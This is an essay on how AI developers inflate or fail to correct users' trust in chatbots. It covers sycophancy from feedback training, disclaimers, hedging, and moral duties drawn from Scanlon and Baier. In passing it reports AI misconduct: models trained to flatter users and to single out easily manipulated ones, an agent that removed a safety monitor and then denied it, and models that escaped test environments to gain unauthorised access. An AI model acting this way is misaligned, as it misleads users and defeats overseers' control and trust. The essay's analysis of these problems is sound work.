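Chatbot developers can inflate users' trust without making any claims. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more common. The scores often come from human judgments, made by paid raters or by users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If people approve of agreeable answers, training will produce more of them, even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

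Suppose 20 of every 100 chatbot users are mistaken about something, and users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. A model that corrects every mistake gets 74 thumbs-up, 64 from the 80 users who were right and ten from the 20 who were wrong. A model that always agrees gets 80, so training on thumbs alone favours the model that misleads a fifth of its users. Agreement would lose its advantage only if at least three in eight of the misled users discovered the error before rating the answer and withheld their approval, which is plausible for broken code but much less likely for medical advice.

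These numbers are invented, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency in real data. When people picked the better of two answers, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of their choice. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

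The new version did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users and launched the new version. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed. The episode looks more like an accident than a plan, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an embarrassing explanation. But the evidence in the update's favour was that users liked it, which is also what keeps them subscribing. A company that relies on user approval to judge its models will tend to miss harms that users enjoy.

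Commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI quickly brought the model back for paying customers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

### Warmth and error

That assurance matters because warmth can come with errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compares five models, including GPT-4o, with versions trained to answer more warmly. Both versions of each model were tested on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

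The warm versions had error rates about seven percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and it also grew when the user sounded sad. The researchers trained some of the models to be cold in the same way, and those did not become less accurate, so the warmth seems to have caused the additional errors, not the extra training.

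The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer that ran only those tests would have seen nothing wrong. The warm models did worst when a user brought them both a worry and a mistaken idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a fairly simple method to add warmth to models that are now old, and a company with more resources may be able to make a model warm without making it less accurate. Warmth also may not increase trust much. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement raised trust, while a friendly tone hardly affected it. A company could therefore keep the friendly tone and train the model to agree with users less, though it would lose some of the approval that agreement brings.

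Average approval can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real users are harder to classify than simulated ones, but a company that tested such a model on a random sample of customers could easily miss the problem.

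### Gaining from silence

A company's silence is harder to document, because an outsider has to show what the company knew and did not say. AI companies have several times announced a new model's capabilities before publishing anything substantial about its safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 with high scores for reasoning and coding, and published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025 as better than most graduate students in every subject, and published its model card in August.

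These cases are weak evidence of exploitation. Google called its first release experimental, and the model card may have been late only because the company was rushing. Few customers read model cards anyway. But until the card appeared, people who wanted to judge the model's safety had little to go on except its capability scores. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that these scores are an unreliable substitute for safety tests.

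A company can also disclose a problem without saying what it implies. cheema complained that Anthropic did this in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, though the complaint relied on a figure on test awareness that Anthropic itself had published.

The Tesla court record contains better evidence of what a company knew. Tesla's system recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts, about one every four days, but the company did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla also had the German survey, which showed that some drivers thought the car could drive itself. Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit" (Fortune, 2025). The ruling decided only what the jury could consider, but the jury later awarded punitive damages.

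Tesla could answer that it did warn McGee, because the car sounded an alert each time he stopped paying attention. After 23 strikeouts, he would have learned little from a general notice. In his case, a longer lockout would have been more useful, and one of the plaintiffs' experts thought it would have prevented the crash.

### Where promotion becomes exploitation

Companies praise their products, and customers expect it. One way to separate honest promotion from exploitation is to ask whether customers would trust the product as much if they knew what the company knows. If they would, the company has persuaded them fairly, even if its advertising is enthusiastic. If they would trust it less, and the company knows this and profits from the extra trust, it is exploiting them.

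Tesla's "ten times safer" claim does badly on this test. A customer who learned that the company had counted mild crashes for everyone else but not for itself would lower his estimate, and Taneja had told investors that the claim would sell subscriptions. Whether Tesla's executives knew about the mismatch is a separate question. They had the data to find out, but nobody has published evidence that they chose the comparison to deceive. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" does better because the name now includes what a buyer most needs to know, that the system requires supervision.

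In the week it released the GPT-4o update, OpenAI apparently did not know how sycophantic the model was, so its mistake was carelessness. If OpenAI had kept the update for a year because people liked it, it would have been using the same model to exploit them.

One weakness of the test is that it rewards companies for not investigating, since a developer that never measures sycophancy has nothing to conceal. A fairer version would include what a company could easily have found out, such as the airbag figures in a federal dataset that Tesla was already using. The test also doesn't set a limit on how many customers can be mistaken. Tesla could point out that 93% of the drivers in its German survey did not think the car could drive itself, and that no product is free of misunderstanding. How much the other 7% matter depends on what they do with the belief. A driver who overrates his car may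 look down for his phone, which is more dangerous than wasting a few dollars on an overrated shampoo.

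## What corrects unwarranted trust

To calibrate trust, a remedy has to make people doubt the answers that are likely to be wrong. A developer can easily lower trust in every answer, for example by putting a red banner above each one, but users will then reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### How to tell whether a remedy works

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts most of its answers, and when he overrules one, he is right half the time. After the developer adds a warning, he overrules the AI more often.

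| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers he accepts, out of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers he accepts, out of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Answers he overrules | 8 | 24 |
| Times he is right to overrule | 4 | 12 |
| His final score | 80 | 80 |

Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong answers that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that he rejects. The warning cuts this user's over-reliance from 80% to 40% but raises his under-reliance from 5% to 15%. His score stays at 80, the same as if he had accepted every answer.

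The warning has replaced eight accepted errors with eight rejected truths, so it helps only if accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a truth. That is probably the case for the man with the sore back, who may bleed if he accepts a wrong answer about ibuprofen but makes a needless phone call to a pharmacist if he rejects a right one. But for someone whose chatbot correctly tells her to go to the emergency department, rejecting the advice is the dangerous mistake.

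With a better remedy, the user would accept only eight errors and still accept 76 truths, which would give him a score of 88. In Lee and See's terms, this remedy would improve the resolution of his trust, whereas the warning mostly lowered its level.

Researchers who report only how often people agree with an AI can't distinguish these outcomes. Agreement also overstates reliance, because people sometimes reach the AI's answer by themselves. In *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024), an experiment on medical questions, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58.4% of the time. Some researchers address this by asking people for an answer before and after they see the AI's advice and counting the changes, but this works only for questions people can attempt unaided.

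### General disclaimers

The easiest remedy is a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) says that such warnings are ubiquitous on the major chatbot platforms, but that users often accept wrong answers anyway.

Medical disclaimers in AI answers have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions drawn from online searches to 17 language models. They counted a disclaimer only when the answer said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, to 0.97% for 2025, an average of four models. When models interpreted medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in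 2025.

A user with a sore back would hardly have noticed the decline in disclaimers. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also found that image models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which they consider a safety concern. Some of the decline could be reasonable, since a more accurate model deserves more trust. But two of the four 2025 models gave no disclaimers on the medical questions, and if disclaimers work, no model was accurate enough to justify omitting them entirely.

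Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they did not test how disclaimers affect readers. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which is still very common. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models. A language model that classified the answers found advice to consult a professional in 85% of them and a statement that the answering model was not qualified in 11%. In a sample where the classifier found the advice in 85% of answers, human coders found it in 74%.

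Flathers and colleagues' data show no clear trend across generations of models. Each of 21 models included a statement that it was not qualified in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 almost always advised patients and caregivers to see a professional, but almost never output a statement that they were not doctors. Developers evidently have considerable control over whether these statements appear.

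Models also varied their caution with the person asking, recommending a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of answers to clinicians who described the same cases. That is sensible, but a recommendation that appears in 95% of answers can't help patients work out which answers are wrong. At best it reminds them that a better source exists, and they may learn to skip it, as people can with a drug checker that raises too many false alarms.

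There is some evidence that general disclaimers work. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limits reduced overtrust. In Volvo's test-track experiments, however, explicit instructions about the driving system's limits did not prevent crashes. A reader can act immediately on a disclaimer next to an answer, whereas a driver has to remember an instruction half an hour later, when the car in front moves aside.

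### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can also express doubt about a particular answer, and the exact words strongly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure" was 68%, though most speakers would struggle to distinguish it from "pretty sure". That gap may be chance, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase.

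*I'm Not Sure, But…* tested hedged AI answers on people who could also use any other resources they liked. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States, divided into four groups, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but…"). The fourth group had no AI.

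Since the AI was right exactly half the time, a reader can estimate over-reliance from the published averages for agreement and accuracy. Accepting a right answer raises both, while accepting a wrong one raises agreement and lowers accuracy. The last two rows of the table show the resulting estimates of how many right and wrong answers people accepted. These estimates are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model.

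| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accepted the AI's right answers | about 95% | about 98% | about 96% | – |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | about 67% | about 52% | about 60% | – |

First-person hedges cut over-reliance by about 15 percentage points, with no sign of increased under-reliance. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and neither effect was statistically significant.

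The result is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. "I'm not sure" was as likely to introduce a right answer as a wrong one, so it could not have helped people identify the wrong ones. It probably led them to check more. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If 95% had been right, nearly all the extra searches would have confirmed the AI's answer.

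Even with the better hedge, people did no better than those who had no AI, 93% of whom searched the internet. This is to be expected, since the AI was right only half the time. The experiment therefore shows that a hedge can limit the damage from a bad source, but it is weaker evidence of how hedges work in a good one.

Hedging can also deter users. People who saw first-person hedges considered the system about as trustworthy as those who saw none (3.86 against 3.90 out of 5), but were less willing to use it (2.91 against 3.25). Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness. A company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction would therefore pick impersonal hedges, even though they had not been shown to help.

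Hedges should help more when they appear mainly with wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities give some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

However, more detail about uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

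People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI more than those who saw no uncertainty, perhaps because marking a few words in red made the rest of the answer look checked. The bar and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also made people less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. They may have treated studying the AI's uncertainty as a substitute for looking the answer up. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

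These results don't contradict those for "I'm not sure". The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. Villavicencio and colleagues also deliberately kept cases where the model was confident and wrong, because current models often are, and displaying the model's confidence could hardly have helped in those cases.

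### Explanations and sources

Explaining an AI's recommendations can make people more likely to accept them, whether they are right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which used three sets of tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Before chatbots, many researchers had expected explanations to fix over-reliance, because a reader who sees the reasons for an answer can in principle find the flaw in them.

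Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI raises their score, so even an explanation that only persuades would have appeared to help.

Chatbots give explanations without being asked, and the same problem has reappeared. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those, participants gave the same wrong answer as their final one. They were slightly more confident in those nine answers than in the four where they disagreed with ChatGPT. Participants said the explanations were important for judging whether ChatGPT was reliable.

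The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. But people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are a useful warning, but most developers would rather remove them, and users will lose that warning if a model becomes more coherent without becoming more accurate.

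Sources helped in that experiment because people could compare them with the answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Links are therefore most useful when readers open them and can judge the content. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, when the answers had no hedges, people clicked a link in only 2.7% of cases but reported using the linked sources in 74.7%. They may have opened the pages some other way or counted a glance at the citation as using the source.

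Showing more of the model's work doesn't solve this. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which people saw each step of a language model's decision process. The participants became more critical but also more overloaded, and their joint performance with the model did not improve.

### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing designs stop people from accepting an AI's answer before they have thought about the question. One design asks for the person's own answer first. Others make people wait for the AI's answer, or show it only on request. People who have committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's, and they notice when the two disagree.

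*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but participants gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

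People with a high "need for cognition", a psychologist's term for how much someone enjoys mental effort, benefited more than others, so those who most needed to be interrupted may have gained the least. *To Trust or to Think* is also an old study of a simple task, and a chatbot conversation has no single moment of decision at which to interrupt the user.

Making a judgment first does not fully protect people from being misled by a modern language model. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered before they saw the AI's advice, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how many right answers the physicians would have lost if they hadn't answered beforehand.

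Requiring users to make their own judgment before they see the assistant's answer also helps only if they know enough to make one. If the assistant had first asked the man with the sore back whether ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, he would have guessed. His guess would have given him no reason to doubt a wrong answer, and he might have switched to another assistant after being asked to guess a few times.

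### Practice with the system's errors

Users could also try a system on questions with known answers and find out each time whether it was right. This should improve resolution directly, because they learn which kinds of answer to doubt.

In the best-known test, which comes from factory automation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who did not. Checking more did not prevent every mistake, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency without removing it. The radiologists in the mammogram study had the opposite training, since the first ten suggestions they received were all correct.

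Practice at spotting errors is harder to arrange with a good chatbot because the chatbot makes few of them. If it gets one answer in a hundred wrong, 20 practice questions have only an 18% chance of including an error. A trainer would have to plant some. But a user who saw five planted errors in 20 questions might conclude that a quarter of all the chatbot's answers are wrong, so the trainer would need to explain that the errors illustrate which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, not how often it is wrong.

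The lesson would also go out of date. A user who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT invents references or is bad at arithmetic would need to relearn its weaknesses after each new model. And feedback teaches people only about errors that someone can identify during the lesson. A practice session could cover drug interactions, because reference works list them, but it could hardly cover advice on whether to leave a job.

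Even with feedback, people may learn from the wrong cue. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites a finding that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. It also notes that, in earlier research, information about a system's accuracy tended to increase reliance. That increase is appropriate if people had underrated the system, but a developer can raise trust too far by quoting only its best score.

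### When correction overshoots

People who see an algorithm make a mistake sometimes abandon it even though it is better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well MBA applicants would do as students. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

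Suppose a user who would get 65 of 100 cases right on his own relies instead on an AI that gets 80 right. If a vivid demonstration of the AI's errors makes him stop using it, he will get 15 fewer cases right. Anyone who measured only over-reliance would record a complete success, because he no longer accepts any wrong answers from the AI.

Corrections to trust do not always overshoot. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Other experiments, by Logg, Minson and Moore, found that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. The results may differ because these participants had not just seen the algorithm fail. Both sets of results are consistent with users trusting a system at first, then abandoning it after one bad experience.

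Chatbots seem less prone to this than forecasting models, because anyone can see when a forecast turns out wrong, whereas a chatbot's user often never finds out. But users do sometimes under-rely on good AI advice. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians left out suggestions that would have improved their plans, and a stronger warning would probably have made them leave out more.

### Safety reports and public statements

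AI developers publish model cards (also called system cards), and some also publish risk reports, which assess how likely their models are to cause serious harm. In principle, these documents are the best available correction for unwarranted trust, because they contain evidence that no user could gather alone.

But they are long and technical, and the man who asks about ibuprofen is unlikely to look for one before he takes a tablet. If he did, he would mostly find averages over fixed sets of tests, which are a poor guide to what happens when a patient forgets to mention a drug. He would also have to know how far to believe the tests, a difficulty cheema raised about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2.

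The reports can still affect ordinary users indirectly. Journalists and researchers read them and write about the worst findings, and hospitals and employers can use them to decide what to buy. A company that must publish bad results also has a reason to fix the problems first, which makes the system safer and users' existing trust better justified. No published study appears to have tested whether any of this changes how much users rely on a model.

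Executives have a much larger audience. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the company's podcast that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", which he found interesting because AI hallucinates. He added that it should be "the tech that you don't trust that much", according to Barchart's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Shocked ‘People Have a High Degree of Trust’* (2025).

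Fifteen months earlier, Altman had been more relaxed. When the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested that people would check facts less as the models improved, Altman answered that he was of two minds, but that people "seem to really understand" that models hallucinate and that they have to check anything critical (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Notes on ChatGPT from Sama with Lex*, 2024).

He may have been right both times. People can know that chatbots make things up and still believe the answer in front of them, and Gillespie and colleagues found both wariness and unchecked work among their survey respondents. A remark on a podcast does nothing about that, because it is like a general disclaimer, heard once, to trust every answer a little less. Nobody appears to have measured its effect.

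### Rules for how models behave

Rules about a model's behaviour take effect whether or not users read them. If a developer trains a model to admit doubt, every user sees the result in conversation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists incorrect medication doses among the errors a model might make. It says a model can reduce the impact of its errors by expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves.

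OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values bear on trust. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model may argue for one side if a user asks it to, but it should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

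The new version also covers cases where a user's immediate wish may not be what he would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should point out what the user may have overlooked and let him decide. For the man with the sore back, the model could ask what else he takes before answering.

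Mowshowitz considers the new version much like the old one, and complains that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Calibrating trust involves many hard cases. A model that mentions every doubt will make the important ones easy to miss, and honesty alone doesn't determine how unsure a model must be before it says so.

OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style and wants style to adapt to what people prefer, which could work against the rules on honesty. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right. If users prefer long, assured answers, a model that adapts to them could sound more reliable than it is, even if every sentence it writes is honest.

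Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with reliance more directly. It asks Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to encourage dependence that is against a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and can reasonably leave the job to Claude. The constitution also sets the goal of a world where people's trust in AI depends on whether that trust is warranted, which is very close to what Lee and See call calibrated trust.

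The test of reflection works well for dependence but less well for error. Most people would endorse relying on an adviser only when it is right. To apply the test to a particular answer, Claude or its user would have to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, which the user doesn't know.

A developer can also state a rule without getting its model to follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The 2025 version contained almost the same admission. Constantin adds that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

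Neither company appears to have published evidence that its rules change how much people rely on its models. The experiments on hedging make an effect plausible, but they used fixed answers and medical quizzes. None followed people through months of ordinary use, when they may stop noticing "I'm not sure" because they see it every day.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether users check more when an answer's hedges follow the model's internal confidence. It could show such answers to a randomly chosen group and compare how often that group and the remaining users check. If users normally question about 28.7% of answers, as in Biswas and Lin's data, the developer would need about 3,700 people in each group, counting one answer per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points. It would also have to include questions with known answers, because extra checking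 is an improvement only if people do more of it when the model is wrong.

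## Do developers have a duty to deflate unwarranted trust?

A developer with happy customers has little commercial reason to find out whether they trust its product too much, but it may have a moral one. A duty to deflate would require developers to lower trust that they know exceeds the evidence. Suppose the man with the sore back uses an assistant whose developer knows that it misses some dangerous drug combinations, and that many customers act on its drug advice because it has been so good at everything else. The argument that the developer owes them a correction is as follows.

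Users expect the system to be safer than the evidence supports. The developer knows this, or would know it if it looked, and it either helped cause the expectation or gains from it. Users who act on the expectation could lose a great deal, and the developer could correct it with little effort or expense. So the developer owes users a correction.

The conclusion that developers have a duty to deflate unwarranted trust depends on a moral principle about other people's mistaken expectations as well as on the facts. Philosophers who write about promises and trust have proposed several such principles.

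### Expectations that one has raised

In *Promises and Practices* (1990), T. M. Scanlon argued that breaking a promise is one example of a more general wrong, misleading people about what one will do. In one of his cases, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river. The first man's spear has landed on the second man's side, and the second man's boomerang has landed on the first's. The first leads the second to think that he will throw back the boomerang if he gets his spear, then takes the spear and walks off. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that the case matters because Scanlon thinks the first man has wronged the second, even though nobody promised anything and the two share no custom of promising.

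Deliberate manipulation of this kind breaks a principle that *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) sets out in full. Two of Scanlon's other principles also cover carelessness. Under the principle of due care, people must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about their conduct if they have good reason to think the others would suffer a significant loss by relying on those expectations. Under the principle of loss prevention, someone who has already raised such an expectation, intentionally or negligently, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

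A developer that promoted its assistant for health questions without testing it on drug interactions would breach its duty of due care at launch. If it later learned that customers were taking tablets on the assistant's advice, it would also have to act to prevent harm.

Scanlon accepts a principle if nobody could reasonably reject it, which means comparing the burdens it imposes with the burdens people would bear without it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, points out that the burdens it imposes can be light, because a speaker who doesn't want to be bound only has to qualify what he says, for instance by adding that he may change his mind. An assistant could similarly say that it has not checked its answer against a drug reference.

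Scanlon was writing about what a person will do, though, and the man's expectation is about how a product will perform. But he presumably also expects that somebody tested the assistant on questions like his, and that the company would tell him about a serious problem. It would therefore be hard to believe the developer if it said it never led him to expect anything of the company itself. The reasoning behind Scanlon's principles also extends to products, because people plan around what they believe and get hurt when the belief is false. Someone who assures a hiker that a bridge is sound without checking it wrongs her in much the same way as someone who misleads her about his own plans.

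The best-known objection to Scanlon's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that it is circular. On his theory, a promise binds because the other person expects the speaker to keep it, but she expects this because the promise binds. Even if the objection succeeds against his account of promises, it doesn't affect the argument here, because the man's confidence in his assistant comes from a year of good answers and not from a belief that the developer has bound itself.

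*Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) raises a different difficulty. Jacob, a high school senior in wartime, calms his worried father by listing his reasons for not enlisting, but makes no promise. When his reasons change, he decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, although he would if he had promised. If that is right, reassurance alone doesn't oblige anyone to make the reassuring statement come true. But Jacob does seem to owe his father some notice before he leaves, and the duty to deflate requires developers only to give notice.

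According to the Pomona notes, Scanlon's principles other than the one on promises let a person choose between warning the other and compensating her. A developer can also make the system as safe as people think it is. Compensation is a poor substitute when the loss is a bleeding stomach. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, Scanlon says that a warning is not always adequate protection once a promise has created an expectation, even if nobody has yet acted on it. A company that promised that pharmacists would review its drug advice would therefore owe its customers the review.

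### Trust that could survive the truth

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts with relationships between unequal parties, which she thought philosophers had neglected in favour of contracts between equals. Her main example is a husband who trusts his wife with the care of their children. If he relies on her fear of him to keep her in line, or she relies on his never finding out what she does, something is wrong with the relationship even while it runs smoothly. She proposes that trust is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on a quality in the other that would weaken if the other knew about that reliance. Love, shared concern and professional pride usually survive such knowledge, unlike fear, ignorance and gullibility.

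Suppose a developer keeps its customers because its answers are mostly right and it fixes the errors it finds. It could tell them this without weakening their reason to stay. Now suppose another developer's customers tend to cancel after comparing its drug advice with a pharmacist's, and the company assumes in its forecasts that few will ever do so. It could not tell its customers this without giving them a reason to leave. Neither company has lied, but the second fails Baier's test because it depends on its customers not checking its advice.

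Baier put several limits on the test. It covers only two people at a time, leaving out their other relationships, and it barely applies to brief encounters. Some ignorance is acceptable, such as the public's ignorance of what its intelligence officers know. By the same reasoning, a developer may keep quiet about how to defeat its safeguards. She also warned that trust "is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy. A customer shown every error his assistant had made might abandon an assistant that deserved his trust. The test can therefore be used to judge what a company depends on, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish everything.

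In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill objected to the common complaint that people trust institutions too little. She thought people should trust only those who are trustworthy, and that they need information they can assess for themselves to do so. Openness alone may just bury them in documents. On this view, developers owe users good evidence, which will raise some people's trust and lower others', so "deflate" is the wrong word for their duty. Someone who asks an assistant whether his medicines are safe together would learn little from a notice that AI can make mistakes. It would be more useful to tell him that, for example, the assistant missed one dangerous combination in ten when the developer tested it on people who take five or more medicines.

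### What developers know and users don't

AI companies know a good deal about their systems that their customers don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

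OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

The Axios story is good evidence of a knowledge gap, but it concerns models that customers can't use. We can't use a model's escape from a test environment to judge whether the man's assistant is worse at pharmacology than he thinks. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

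The companies have disclosed some of this themselves. In August, Anthropic said that its staff were heavily using a stronger "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

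Developers may still sound less worried in public than they are. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but voice fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that more senior employees were more concerned. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous.

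More ordinary knowledge would oblige the developer to correct the man's belief. The company can sample conversations to see how often people say they are about to act on drug advice. It can also test the assistant against a standard reference, as Ceylan and colleagues did. A company that can afford to train a model can afford these checks. If it hasn't made them, ignorance is no excuse, because the principle of due care applies to what it had good reason to find out.

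### A developer that said nothing false

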